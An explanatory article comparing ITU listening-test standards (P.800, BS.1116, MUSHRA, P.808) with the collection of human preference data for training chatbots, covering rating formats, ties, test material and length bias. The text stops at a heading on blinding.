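# Listening-test standards and the collection of reliable human preference data

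## Listening tests, preference datasets and how they correspond

A listening test is an experiment in which people hear speech or music that has passed through equipment and give their opinion of it, usually on a short scale. Telephone and broadcast engineers have run such tests for decades, following international standards. A preference dataset is a collection of human choices or ratings among the outputs of generative models, such as chatbots. Developers use these datasets to train models or compare them. Both methods turn people's opinions into numbers that others rely on.

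The two fields use different words for the same things. The person who judges is called an assessor, subject or listener in audio standards and an annotator or labeler in AI papers; "rater" here covers all of these. The item is the source material, whether a music excerpt, a spoken sentence or a written prompt. The system is whatever processes or answers the item.

### Why engineers asked listeners

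*Voiceband Quality-of-Service Issues in the Post Divestiture Environment* (Hoffmeyer, 1985), a report for the US Department of Commerce, lists echo, noise and loss of signal strength among the things that are easy to measure on a telephone line. Hoffmeyer wrote that nobody had fully worked out how such measurements translate into perceived quality. The problem mattered commercially because the break-up of AT&T had just left a typical long-distance call in the hands of three companies. Each company's part of the line could meet its own specification while the whole call sounded bad. Researchers had put considerable work into instruments that would score speech automatically, but no single measure was widely accepted.

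Codecs, which compress and restore audio, usually with some loss of quality, made the problem worse. Plain digital telephony (PCM) sends 64,000 bits a second. A later scheme, ADPCM, can use half that because it sends only the difference between each sample and a prediction of it. The existing instrument test, which used pure tones and bands of noise, suited PCM. But it did not properly measure the distortion that ADPCM introduces, according to *Methods for Subjective Determination of Transmission Quality* (1988) from the CCITT, the international committee for telephone standards. The committee concluded that tests with human listeners, with known reference conditions included, were "the only suitable method" for judging how well digital equipment carries speech. It added that even a good instrument would still need to be checked against listeners.

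This difficulty is greater with music codecs. They discard sound that the ear is unlikely to miss, so a large numerical error can bother listeners less than a small one. ITU's *Methods for the Subjective Assessment of Small Impairments in Audio Systems* (1997) warned that classical objective methods might not be adequate for advanced codecs. The 2015 edition repeats the warning word for word, although by then engineers had spent two decades developing instruments that imitate hearing.

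### The mean opinion score

The usual summary of a listening test is the mean opinion score, or MOS. Each rater picks one of five words, and the analyst converts the words to numbers (excellent 5, good 4, fair 3, poor 2, bad 1) and averages them. Four raters who answer excellent, good, good and poor produce a MOS of 3.75. In the typical laboratory experiment that Hoffmeyer describes, engineers varied one property of the line, such as loss, held the others constant, and plotted how many raters answered "good" or better and how many "poor" or worse.

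A MOS means little unless the reader knows which test produced it. CCITT's *Telephone Transmission Quality* (1985) includes a survey for people who have just made an international call, which uses a four-word scale scored from 4 down to 1. The committee chose four options because people often cannot distinguish more than that when they hear them read aloud. A score of 3 therefore means "good" in that survey but "fair" in the laboratory. ITU's later *Mean Opinion Score (MOS) terminology* requires anyone who reports a MOS to make clear whether it concerns listening, talking or conversation, and whether it came from people or from a model that predicts their answers.

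### From telephone opinion tests to P.808

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the United Nations agency through which governments and companies agree on technical standards for telecommunications and radio. Its telephone branch is ITU-T, called the CCITT until 1993, and its radio branch, ITU-R, handles the radio spectrum and broadcasting. Both publish numbered documents called Recommendations, prefixed P for telephone quality and BS for broadcast sound. CCITT's *Telephone Transmission Quality* (1989) describes these as guidance to telephone administrations and manufacturers, though national bodies often write them into their own specifications.

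The early telephone tests were conversations. British Telecom had pairs of people describe a picture postcard to each other over a test line. In Bell Laboratories' SIBYL method, staff volunteered to let equipment secretly degrade a small share of their ordinary internal calls, and after an affected call they dialled a digit to give their opinion. The CCITT's rules, then numbered P.74, recommended conversation tests, with listening-only tests as a supplement.

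The rules became P.80 in 1988 and kept that order of preference. The CCITT allowed listening-only tests for faults that affect people only as listeners, but warned that the results could be misleading, for instance about heavy circuit noise. It wanted laboratories to compare the results with those from full conversations before trusting them. The next edition, ITU's *Methods for Subjective Determination of Transmission Quality* (1993), has separate annexes for conversation tests and for two kinds of listening test. In August 1996 it became P.800, ITU's *Methods for subjective determination of transmission quality* (1996), which added an annex on comparing two samples.

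Broadcasters had different needs. In July 1994, ITU-R approved BS.1116 for testing codecs so good that raters miss the damage unless the experimenter rigorously controls the conditions. Internet audio came later and was plainly worse than the original because of the limited connections of the time. BS.1116 separated systems poorly at the bottom of its scale, so a European Broadcasting Union project group tried the telephone methods on broadcast material instead. It found that none of them combined an absolute scale, comparison with a reference and small margins of error from a reasonable number of raters. ITU-R responded in June 2001 with BS.1534, better known as MUSHRA, in which raters score several versions of one excerpt side by side. Its current text, ITU's *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015), still calls listening tests the most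 reliable way to measure audio quality.

The last step was to move raters out of the laboratory. ITU's P.808, *Subjective evaluation of speech quality with a crowdsourcing approach* (2021), covers tests with online workers. Its first edition dates from June 2018.

Between October 2024 and December 2025, the ITU's catalogue listed these editions as in force: P.800 (August 1996), BS.1116-3 (February 2015), BS.1534-3 (October 2015) and P.808 (June 2021). P.800, the main telephone method, is thirty years old.

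### How a preference dataset becomes a trained model

A developer starts with a prompt, which might be a question, a request for a story or a piece of broken code. One or more models produce two or more answers. A rater reads them and marks the better one, or sometimes rates a single answer. The developer repeats this, often many thousands of times, and then usually trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict which output people would prefer. The developer then adjusts the language model so that the reward model scores its answers highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

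Most reward models rest on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give output A the reward rA and output B the reward rB. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If rA is 2 and rB is 1, the difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability that a rater picks A is 1/1.37, or about 73%. Equal rewards give 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as rA rises further above rB.

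Training uses the formula in reverse, to estimate rewards from recorded choices. An algorithm adjusts the reward model to make those choices as probable as it can. If 73 of 100 raters chose A, a reward gap of about 1 fits best. When each pair has only one vote, training estimates the gap from votes on similar pairs. The prediction depends only on the gap, so rewards of 102 and 101 also predict 73%. A single reward therefore can't be read as a rating such as "good" or "fair".

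Telephone researchers had a similar idea in the iso-preference test, which Hoffmeyer also describes. Raters compare a speech signal with a reference at various noise levels. The score is the reference's signal-to-noise ratio at the point where the votes split evenly, which is where the two rewards in the formula are equal. The telephone version has the advantage of a score in decibels, which another laboratory can reproduce.

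Developers can also do without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, divides an answer's probability under the model in training by its probability under the model before this training began. The answer's reward is a constant times the logarithm of that ratio. When these rewards are used in the same formula, training on the choices raises the probability of the preferred answers relative to the rejected ones.

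Either way, the developer treats a click as a measurement. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue for checking the validity of such data first. They say the standard procedure assumes that each person has a preference, that the task captures it, and that pooling the answers of people who disagree recovers the true signal. They accept this as a fair approximation when one answer is clearly better, but they worry about harder cases, and this concern applies directly to the formula. A rater who picks A 75% of the time may have a weak but real preference for A, have no view at all, or be responding to surface wording or the order of the answers, and models of this type do not distinguish these cases.

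### What matches and what does not

| Common term | Listening test | Preference dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Excerpt of speech or music | Prompt |
| System | Codec | Generative model |
| Thing judged | Decoded recording | Answer |
| Rater | Listener | Annotator |
| Score | MOS | Reward |
| Standard of comparison | The original recording, in most codec tests | None, for open-ended prompts |

The correspondence is loosest in the row for the score. A MOS averages opinions that people gave about a clip or a system, whereas a reward is a prediction that a reward model can make even for an answer no rater has seen. Engineers use a MOS to decide whether to adopt a codec, without changing the codec itself. Training on a reward changes the system being scored, so the raters' quirks can end up in its behaviour.

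The table omits one similarity. A rater who reads two finished replies judges an exchange without taking part in it, as the listener does in a listening-only test. The CCITT's old warning that such results should be checked against real conversations seems to apply here too, although a chatbot's faults are different in kind.

The main difference is in the bottom row. Codec tests usually measure fidelity, meaning closeness to an original. In the BS.1116 procedure, ITU's *Methods for the subjective assessment of small impairments in audio systems* (2015), the rater always has the original at hand, and any difference the rater perceives counts as an impairment. A codec that made a dull recording pleasantly brighter would therefore score lower. The rater's taste hardly matters, and the experimenter knows before the test begins what a perfect result would be. The telephone MOS test is less strict,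 since the rater hears only the processed speech and has to compare it with a general idea of how a voice should sound, but the system is still meant to deliver the original voice unchanged.

When two models each write a letter of condolence, there is no original to compare the letters with, so raters have to apply their own standards, which differ. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Those three raters could disagree about every pair of responses even if each were perfectly consistent. Ratings of sums and translations come closer to measuring fidelity, because a sum has a right answer and a translation has a source text.

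Audio engineers also sometimes have no reference to compare against. In its guide to choosing a listening test, ITU (2019) recommends BS.1116 or BS.1534 when there is a reference, and BS.2132 when fidelity to one is "not appropriate or not possible". The guide's examples of audio evaluation include comparing home-cinema systems with no known best target to find out which of them, if any, sounds best. A reference can also be a version that represents the producer's intent rather than untouched sound. Of the ITU methods, BS.2132 is the most similar to a chatbot comparison, though sound systems playing the same programme differ in far fewer ways than two chatbot-written letters of condolence.

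## Choosing the question and the rating scale

A laboratory planning a listening test must decide which clips raters will hear together and which answers they can give. Both decisions limit what the results can show. Someone who hears a clip on its own can say it sounds poor, but may miss a faint hiss that would be obvious next to the original.

### Five ways to ask a listener

Absolute category rating (ACR) is the ordinary MOS test, in which raters hear one clip and choose one of five words to rate it. It is quick and fairly close to real telephone use, but raters' standards drift. In *An Open source Implementation of ITU-T Recommendation P.808 with Validation*, Naderi and Cutler (2020) had five different groups score the same 700 clips on five days. The average scores changed from day to day, but the differences between scores from the same day were steadier. One noise-removal model beat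 the untreated recordings by 0.42 to 0.52 points every time. On a measure of agreement between runs where 1 is perfect, the raw scores reached 0.719 and the differences reached 0.907. The difference between two ACR scores from the same test is therefore safer to quote than either score alone.

In degradation category rating (DCR), the rater hears the original first, knows that it is the original, and then hears the processed version. The rater scores the degradation from 5 (inaudible) to 1 (very annoying). Hearing the original exposes faults that a rater might otherwise take for part of the recording. However, the scale has no score for improvement, so a rater can't record that a noise-removal system has made a crackly recording cleaner.

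Comparison category rating (CCR) lets raters score a processed clip as better or worse than the original. The rater hears the two clips in random order, without knowing which is the original, and scores the second against the first from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). If the processed clip came first, the analyst reverses the sign, so a rating of +1 becomes −1. Hiding the order stops raters from marking a clip down just because they know it has been processed.

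In the BS.1116 test for very small faults, the rater can switch almost instantly among three recordings, A, B and C, and repeat them at will. A is the original. B and C are a second copy of the original and the codec's output, in random order. The rater grades both against A on a scale from 5.0 ("imperceptible") to 1.0 ("very annoying"), in steps of 0.1. One of them should get 5.0 because it is identical to A, so the rater is also trying to identify that copy. The ITU requires fast switching because people remember fine details of sound only briefly. It advises against using the method for large, obvious faults, because the test then wastes time and can be less reliable than a simpler one.

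Obvious faults create a different problem, which ITU gives as the reason for MUSHRA. Two mediocre codecs may each sound very different from the original but be close to each other in quality. Raters who heard the two together might agree that A is better than B, but if they only compare each codec with the original, that difference may not show in their ratings. So in MUSHRA the rater gets every version of an excerpt on one screen, each with a slider that runs from 0 to 100 in five equal bands from "bad" to "excellent". A test of eight codecs has eleven sliders, because the experimenter adds an unmarked copy of the original and two deliberately degraded versions. According to ITU, raters tend to make a rough estimate, sort the versions into order and then settle on numbers.

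Ideally the scores fall between 20 and 80. If most systems score between 80 and 100, the ITU warns that the results may be invalid, likely because the raters are inexperienced, the excerpts are too easy for the codecs, or the codecs are too good for this method. MUSHRA scores also depend on the other clips on the screen, partly because raters tend to spread their scores over the whole scale, so a 60 in one test need not match a 60 in another.

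Side-by-side rating takes far fewer trials than pairwise comparison. Twelve versions of one excerpt form 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs, and a complete pairwise test needs a trial for each. One MUSHRA trial covers all twelve, the most that ITU recommends, with twelve scores. Those scores imply an order for all 66 pairs, although the rater may never have compared some of them directly. A person judging separate pairs can also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which scores on a single scale cannot express. For tests without a reference, ITU's *General methods for the subjective assessment of sound quality* (2019) recommends smaller sets of five to nine versions, and gives the example of splitting 14 into two trials of seven.

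### One attribute per trial

Both BS.1116 and MUSHRA discourage asking several questions about the same clip. ITU reasons that raters who have to grade tone, stereo position and overall quality at once may become overburdened or confused, which can make all their grades unreliable. It prefers a single attribute, "basic audio quality", which covers any difference the rater hears from the original. A laboratory that also wants grades for stereo position collects them in separate trials, after the overall grade.

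One overall grade is adequate when an original defines what counts as a fault, but for chatbot answers it can hide important problems. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) compared raters' overall scores with their reports of ten types of error. Six types affected the overall score. Refusing to answer had the strongest effect, while factual errors and inconsistency had much weaker effects.

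Raters also struggled with the obvious remedy, which is to ask about each type of error separately. The researchers paired some answers with the wrong prompt, which makes an answer irrelevant but no less factual or consistent with itself. Raters still marked these answers down for factual errors and contradiction. ITU's rule is meant to prevent similar confusion, but the experiment did not test whether separate trials would have prevented it. An irrelevant answer might still seem less factual when raters are asked only about factuality. The researchers expected that precise instructions, several examples and training would partly help.

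### Verbal labels and per-rater normalisation

Audio researchers disagree about whether the words on a rating scale help. In a note to the BS.1116 scale, the ITU says that labels at intermediate points can introduce bias. It lets laboratories remove them and keep only the numbers, as long as the rater knows which end is which. Using only numbers may also make it easier to compare tests in different languages, since the distance between "poor" and "bad" may differ between English, French and Japanese.

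The wording varies even in English. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, lists several versions of the DCR labels and notes that MPEG, the group behind many video compression standards, has used the DCR procedure with the ACR words "excellent" to "bad". The current standard for video tests, ITU's *Subjective video quality assessment methods for multimedia applications* (2023), accepts new labels but describes adding levels to the scale as controversial.

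After reviewing about fifteen years of data in *On Some Biases Encountered in Modern Audio Quality Listening Tests (Part 2)*, Zielinski (2016) concluded that the methods are inherently relative, and that researchers should not call a system "good" just because its score lies beside that word. Supporters of labels argue that a broadcaster choosing a codec cannot interpret a bare 3.4. ITU accepts that nobody can interpret the results in absolute terms without labels. If Zielinski is right, however, labels do not really make that interpretation possible either.

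A laboratory that removes the labels must also correct for each rater's habits. ITU's formula is

Z = (x − rater's mean) / rater's standard deviation × panel's standard deviation + panel's mean

where x is the original score, Z is the corrected one, and the means and standard deviations come from one session. Take a generous rater whose scores average 4.2, with a standard deviation of only 0.3, in a panel with a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The rater gives a codec 3.9. That is (3.9 − 4.2) / 0.3 = −1, or one standard deviation below this rater's usual score. One panel standard deviation below the panel's mean is 3.5 − 0.8 = 2.7, so the 3.9 becomes 2.7. On the labelled scale, the codec would have gone from almost "perceptible, but not annoying" to a little worse than "slightly annoying".

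The correction assumes that the rater hears the same things as other raters but uses the scale differently. If the rater notices fewer faults, or happened to get easier excerpts, the formula erases a real difference. It also magnifies small errors, so a careless 0.1 becomes 0.27. A rating of 5.0 from the same rater becomes about 5.6, which is off the scale.

### Do ratings and choices agree?

Asking raters to choose between two answers avoids this problem, because a generous rater and a severe one can pick the same answer even if they never agree on what deserves a 4. But the choice may not match the ratings the same person would have given. ITU cautions that scores on a comparison scale and differences between separate ratings are "not equivalent" in general.

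*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared ratings with pairwise choices for language-model answers. People rated single answers from 1 to 7 and, separately, chose between pairs of the same answers, with "equal" as an option. The ratings and choices disagreed for 58% of 500 pairs. That figure overstates the conflict because it includes every pair with equal ratings where the rater then chose a side, and raters had given many answers the top score of 7. People also disagree when they use the same format. A fourth rater's choice matched the verdict of three others only 62.7% of the time, even with half credit when just one of the two was "equal".

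The format also changed which system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's choices and another on its ratings, then used each to select the best of several answers from Alpaca-7B, a small early model. When people judged the selected answers by choosing, the choice-trained model improved on Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained model by 5.3. When people gave ratings instead, the gains were 4 points for the choice-trained model and 5 for the rating-trained model.

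*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides a more closely matched comparison, using art. Fifteen experts judged 150 Chinese paintings on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique, both by rating each painting from 1 to 5 and by comparing pairs, with ties allowed. The researchers then ranked the paintings by each expert's answers and measured how well the experts' rankings agreed, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical). Agreement was 0.795 for pairwise choices and 0.697 for ratings. It was higher for choices in 14 of the 15 combinations of painting type and quality, usually by more on subjective qualities such as artistic conception.

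The choices took about twelve times as many judgements (45,900 against 3,750), but Zhao and colleagues report that the advantage remained when they equalised the numbers. However, the choices did not provide a scale. They could show that one landscape was better than another, but not whether either was good, and they gave no basis for comparing landscapes with figure paintings. The researchers therefore took the order from the choices and fixed the scale using paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on. With these fixed points, the scores from two standard ways of analysing the choices differed by an average of 0.16 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.28 without them.

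### Ties and strength of preference

In the simplest preference format, the rater has to pick A or B. *SoliReward* (2025), a paper on reward models for video, argues that this adds noise when two clips are about equally good, because the rater must still choose one. Yet according to *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), few human preference datasets let raters express indifference, because a tie seems uninformative.

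People use the tie option when they have it. *TODO* (2024) counted ties in 29.4% of a published set of votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a median tie rate of 11.4% among pairs of Arena models with at least 200 decisive votes each, rising to 21.1% when the models were closely matched. The result also depends on how the analyst counts ties. If 48 people choose A, 32 choose B and 20 call it a tie, A's share of the vote is 60% without the ties, but 58% if each tie counts as half a vote for each side.

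A tie can be informative in training. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) uses an extension of the Bradley–Terry formula in which A has to lead by more than a threshold t before it wins:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB − t)))

The formula for B swaps the two rewards, and the remaining probability goes to a tie. With t at 0.5, two equal rewards give a tie about 24% of the time. A gap of 1 reduces that to about 20%, and a gap of 3 to 5%, so a recorded tie is evidence that the two rewards are close. But the threshold probably varies from person to person, so a tie button brings back some of the personal differences in scale use that choosing was supposed to remove.

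*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) disputes the idea that a tie means two models are equally good. It examined three sets of real votes and four ways of turning votes into model ratings. Ignoring ties when updating the ratings improved predictions of later votes by a relative 1–3%, even though those later votes included ties. The difficulty and subjectivity of the question predicted ties better than the closeness of the models did. This need not contradict the higher tie rate among closely matched models, since both the question and the closeness of the models can affect how often they tie. For example, two chatbots asked for the capital of France will usually tie even if one is much better than the other.

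A tie can also mean that the rater does not know. The video standard lists a skip option as an acceptable change. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) included an "I don't know" option in all six rating forms it tested, separate from any way of marking a tie. In the choice and ranking forms, the software discarded both "I don't know" answers and ties because the algorithm could not use them.

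Asking how strongly the rater prefers A, as CCR does, should recover some of the information that a bare choice loses, but so far it has helped little. *ResponseRank* (2025) used MultiPref, a preference dataset in which raters marked each preference as clear or slight. Adding these marks to reward-model training improved accuracy on a standard test by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance. According to the paper, the likely reasons for the small gain are that raters report their own strength of preference unreliably and that one label was much more common than the other.

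### Ranking several outputs at once

Some developers show raters more than two answers together, much as MUSHRA does with codecs. Ou and colleagues tested this with 360 people, who gave repeated feedback to software that summarised news articles or adjusted the colours of photographs. Lists took longer per round than pairs, but no longer per item. The researchers recommend a list in which raters can leave gaps between ranks to show how strongly they prefer one item to the next, which resembles a set of MUSHRA sliders.

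A smaller trial in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also favoured groupwise comparison. Ten experts spent 21 minutes with a pairwise tool and 21 minutes with a group tool, and the group tool produced the better-trained system in seven of ten sessions. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because if the tools were equally good, the group tool would still win seven or more of ten sessions about 17% of the time.

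Showing more answers can give misleading results if the rater marks only the best one. Suppose that 60 of 100 raters like detailed answers and 40 like short ones, and the screen shows three nearly identical detailed answers and one short one. The detailed votes split 20, 20 and 20, and the short answer wins with 40. A reward model trained in the usual way will predict that the short answer beats each detailed one by two to one, although it would lose 40 to 60 in a direct comparison. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) demonstrated this failure with simulated raters. A reward model trained on pairs picked the preferred answer about 70% of the time, while one trained on sets of four did worse than random guessing. MUSHRA avoids the problem because raters score every version separately, so near-copies do not take votes from one another.

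### When both answers are bad

Most of all, a forced choice loses information about absolute quality. The table shows what a rater could record for two equally good answers and for two equally useless ones.

| Format | Both excellent | Both useless |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | A or B | A or B |
| Choice with a tie option | Tie | Tie |
| Strength of preference | Slightly A or slightly B | Slightly A or slightly B |
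| Ranking with ties | Joint first | Joint first |
| Separate ratings, 1 to 5 | 5 and 5 | 1 and 1 |
| Choice with "reject all" | A or B | Neither |

Only the last two formats separate the cases. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) proposes the last one and assigns a fixed reward of 0 to rejecting everything. The probability of each outcome is then proportional to the exponential of its reward. If A and B have rewards of 2 and 1, raters should reject both about 9% of the time. With rewards of −1 and −2, they should reject both about 67% of the time. In a forced choice, they should pick A about 73% of the time in both cases, because the difference in reward is still 1.

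A reward above zero then means that the answer is acceptable for that prompt. The rater still has to decide what counts as acceptable, and a severe rater will reject answers that a generous one accepts.

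## Choosing test material and removing irrelevant differences

Even with a good rating scale, raters cannot distinguish two codecs on an excerpt that both reproduce perfectly, so the choice of material limits what a test can detect. The experimenter also has to remove differences unrelated to quality. Otherwise raters may prefer a system just because it is slightly louder.

### Critical material

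For MUSHRA tests, ITU requires "critical" material, meaning excerpts that stress the systems under test. No excerpt stresses every codec. Applause might reveal flaws in one codec and a solo voice flaws in another, so the experimenter has to search for suitable material for each test. ITU warns that this search usually takes a long time and that, without it, the test will fail to reveal differences.

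A small group of expert listeners selects the test material. They start from a very broad range of recordings, know roughly which faults to expect, and consider every system in the test. They may use anything that a broadcaster might plausibly transmit, but not synthetic signals built to break one system, because a codec's failure on a sound that nobody will broadcast matters little in practice. The experts should also avoid recordings so appealing or so tedious that raters stop listening for faults.

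The ITU suggests using about 1.5 times as many excerpts as there are systems under test, with a minimum of five and the same number for every system. A test of eight codecs would need 12 excerpts, and a test of three would need five, because the formula gives only 4.5.

Choosing difficult excerpts makes a test less realistic. A codec that garbles applause but handles everything else well will seem worse in such a test than it would over a week of radio. The ITU tells the experts to consider how often each type of material occurs in real broadcasts, but leaves the balance to their judgement.

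### When "no difference" is a valid result

If raters cannot tell a codec's output from the original, the codec may be excellent, or the excerpts may have been too easy, the headphones poor or the raters inattentive. The ITU does not accept a finding of no difference until the experimenter has shown that the test was sensitive enough to detect one.

For BS.1116 tests, ITU describes a way to check that a test is sensitive enough to reveal differences. The experimenter adds recordings with faults that, according to earlier research, expert listeners can hear and inexpert ones cannot. If every rater identifies these faults but hears no difference elsewhere, that is evidence that the codec is transparent. If any rater misses them, the result is inconclusive, and the experimenter has to replace the raters who failed, fix any other weakness and run the test again.

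A test of written answers can be insensitive too. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality (excellent, good and intermediate). They recruited 51 lawyers, who compared pairs of answers on some tasks and scored single answers against a detailed marking scheme on others. The lawyers favoured the answer of higher intended quality 66.9% of the time when comparing pairs, but only 54.2% of the time when using the marking scheme, where 50% is chance. A laboratory that had used only the marking scheme could easily have concluded that the answers hardly differed.

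Yang and colleagues also avoided making the differences too obvious, because almost any rating method would succeed on very easy pairs. When they produced the answers in other ways, such as with models of different sizes, an AI judge could pick the better answer up to 90% of the time. The method they chose reduced this to just under 70%.

### Choosing prompts

Prompts can also be too easy. If two models both answer a simple factual question correctly, a rater who has to choose will pick more or less at random, or go by style. Suppose model A wins 70% of votes on hard prompts and 50% on easy ones, and 80% of the prompts are easy. A's overall share is then 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 50% = 54%. Distinguishing that lead from chance at the usual 95% level takes about 600 votes. With only the hard prompts, about 24 votes would be enough.

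However, if users mostly ask easy questions, 54% describes their experience better than 70%. Developers should therefore use hard prompts to find out which model is better, and typical prompts to find out how much the difference matters. ITU's rule against synthetic signals seems sensible for both purposes, so a nonsense string known to derail one model should be kept for security tests.

A developer can also try to predict which pairs will produce a clear preference. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026), 94 people rated pairs of chatbot answers to 100 prompts. Half read the answers, and half heard them spoken by a synthetic voice. The two groups favoured the same answer for only 53 of the 100 prompts, which is close to chance. They agreed more often when the two answers' average ratings were further apart, though few pairs had large gaps. Some of the disagreement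 probably reflects real differences between reading and listening, but the pattern suggests that preferences between closely rated answers are unreliable.

Broukhim and colleagues also found that ratings from AI models could predict how well human raters would agree, so developers could use such ratings to select pairs. Similarly, ITU mentions that models of human hearing might one day help to find critical audio excerpts. However, an AI filter could discard pairs whose differences matter to people but don't affect the filter's ratings.

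### Matching loudness

Listeners tend to prefer the louder of two otherwise identical clips. SoundGuys' *What's the loudness war?* (2021), an article on an audio equipment site, illustrates this with two copies of the same music, one of them 2 decibels quieter. A codec that slightly raised the volume could therefore win a comparison without preserving the sound any better.

To prevent this, the ITU has a group of skilled listeners adjust the loudness of each excerpt by ear and agree on an overall level before the test. A MUSHRA rater may then raise or lower the volume by up to 4 decibels from the reference level, but may not change it within an excerpt, because that would let the rater make one codec's version louder than another's.

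Listeners can still prefer one version of a clip over another after loudness is matched. *Listener preferences for alternative dynamic range compressed audio configurations* examined dynamic range compression, which narrows the gap between loud and quiet passages. Producers often use it to make music louder overall. In the study, 130 people made 13 comparisons between clips with equalised loudness. They still tended to prefer some moderately compressed versions, and a difference in volume could not explain the preference.

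### Do raters favour longer answers?

The closest counterpart to loudness in text is length. In the original JudgmentBench data, the answer intended to be better was also longer in 99.3% of pairs. The lawyers chose the answer intended to be better 66.9% of the time, so they were clearly not just picking the longer one. But it was impossible to tell from these data how much its length had helped it get chosen.

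To find out, Yang and colleagues kept each excellent answer and had the model write a longer version of the weaker one. If the excellent answer had 1,400 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new version had about 1,800, making it about 400 words longer than the excellent answer instead of 400 shorter. Twelve of the lawyers judged 300 of these altered pairs. They had chosen the excellent answer in 70.3% of the original pairs, but chose it in only 43.7% of the altered ones.

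If being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, half of that drop, or 13.3 percentage points, is the advantage the excellent answers originally got from length. At equal length, they would win 57% of the time, the average of the two win rates. Length then accounts for about 66% of their original lead over chance (margin of error about 44% to 94%). The rewriting may also have changed the quality of the weaker answers, since a longer legal analysis can cover more points.

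Broukhim and colleagues found a preference for longer answers in both speech and text, even though their listeners had to play each clip to the end. On a 100-point scale, the same increase in length raised ratings by an estimated 4.9 points for text and 3.5 for speech. This difference was only just statistically significant, and better content cannot explain it because the words were identical. Readers may be responding to the sight of a long answer, or listeners may be losing patience with a long recording.

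*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared pairwise preferences for clinical answers with separate scores for qualities such as accuracy and harmlessness. The preferred answers were systematically longer, and the answers that did best in the comparisons tended to score worse on safety.

Formatting seems to matter less than length. *WorldPM* (2025) tested adjusting for length and for markdown, the codes that produce headings, bold type and lists. Length had more influence, though adjusting for both worked better than for either alone. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) examined votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots. It analysed length, formatting and language together and found that many of their associations with votes overlapped. Analysing bullet points alone could therefore make them appear to have an effect that comes from length.

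These preferences can carry over into a trained model. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), training with one of the reward models made a chatbot's answers substantially longer and more heavily formatted.

### Length as a real merit

Raters may have good reason to prefer longer answers. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often like detailed answers, which are naturally longer, and sometimes ask for them. A legal memo that covers the exceptions to a rule, for example, needs more words than one that omits them.

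An audio engineer can equalise loudness with little risk because loudness is rarely a merit. A listener who wants a codec's output louder can turn it up without changing the music. But a reader cannot add an exception that a short memo leaves out, so a developer who removes every effect of length will also remove some of what makes good answers good. The developer needs to distinguish padding from words that help the reader, which is not possible from a word count alone.

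### Matching, instructions and statistical correction

Matching answers before anyone rates them is the most direct remedy, but cutting text to length can change what it does. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) shortened 519 answers to target lengths by keeping the opening and stopping at the end of a sentence. The cuts reached the targets closely, with a typical error of 16 characters. But they also removed much of the material in which a chatbot qualifies its answer or asks for more information:

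| Feature | Answers with it before cutting | After cutting |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges | 51.5% | 23.5% |
| Clarifying questions | 33.7% | 8.7% |
| Requests for more information | 25.4% | 7.1% |
| Formatted lists | 58.0% | 15.2% |

Raters comparing the shortened answers would be judging a chatbot that sounds more abrupt and confident than the one that wrote them. Asking the model to write to a set length avoids this problem. Yang and colleagues did this for their longer answers, repeating the request with an adjusted word count until the answer was within 5% of the target. But matching lengths hides a real fault if a model normally rambles. Matching makes most sense when the user's own prompt sets a length, because keeping to that length is then part of the task.

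Telling raters to ignore length takes less effort, but there is little evidence that it works. The instruction is also hard to follow, because raters can't easily credit extra detail while ignoring the words that provide it. Asking them to mark down repetition and irrelevant material would be clearer.

Statistical correction leaves the answers alone and adjusts the results. The developer adds a term for length to the Bradley–Terry formula:

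P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB + b × d)))

Here d is how many hundreds of words longer A's answer is than B's, and b is the effect of each extra hundred words, which the developer estimates from all the votes. If b is 0.2 and A's answers are 300 words longer, the length term is 0.6, so A should win about 65% of votes even if the two models are equally good. If A actually wins 73%, its corrected win rate for answers of equal length is about 60%.

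Chatbot Arena's style-controlled ranking uses this approach, with terms for length and markdown. Length-controlled AlpacaEval, introduced by Yann Dubois and colleagues in 2024, applies a similar correction to an AI judge's verdicts, estimating what they would have been if both answers had been equally long. A correction estimated from an AI judge may not suit human votes, because people and AI judges can have different biases.

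Correcting for length works only if length and quality vary separately. In the original JudgmentBench pairs they almost never did, so no formula could have separated their effects, and the researchers had to create pairs in which the weaker answer was longer. A formula that counts every extra hundred words equally would also fit raters like these lawyers badly, because the original pairs showed no clear evidence that larger gaps in length had larger effects. The lawyers chose the higher-quality answer 64.0% of the time when the gap was at most 337 words, and 65.7% when it was more than 960.

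Correcting for length can also remove more than the effect of padding. In *WorldPM*, test scores for complexity changed significantly after the adjustment for length, because complex answers also tended to be long. It is probably safest to publish both the original and corrected rankings. If two models change places, the developer can ask raters to compare versions of similar length before deciding which model is better.

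### Blinding

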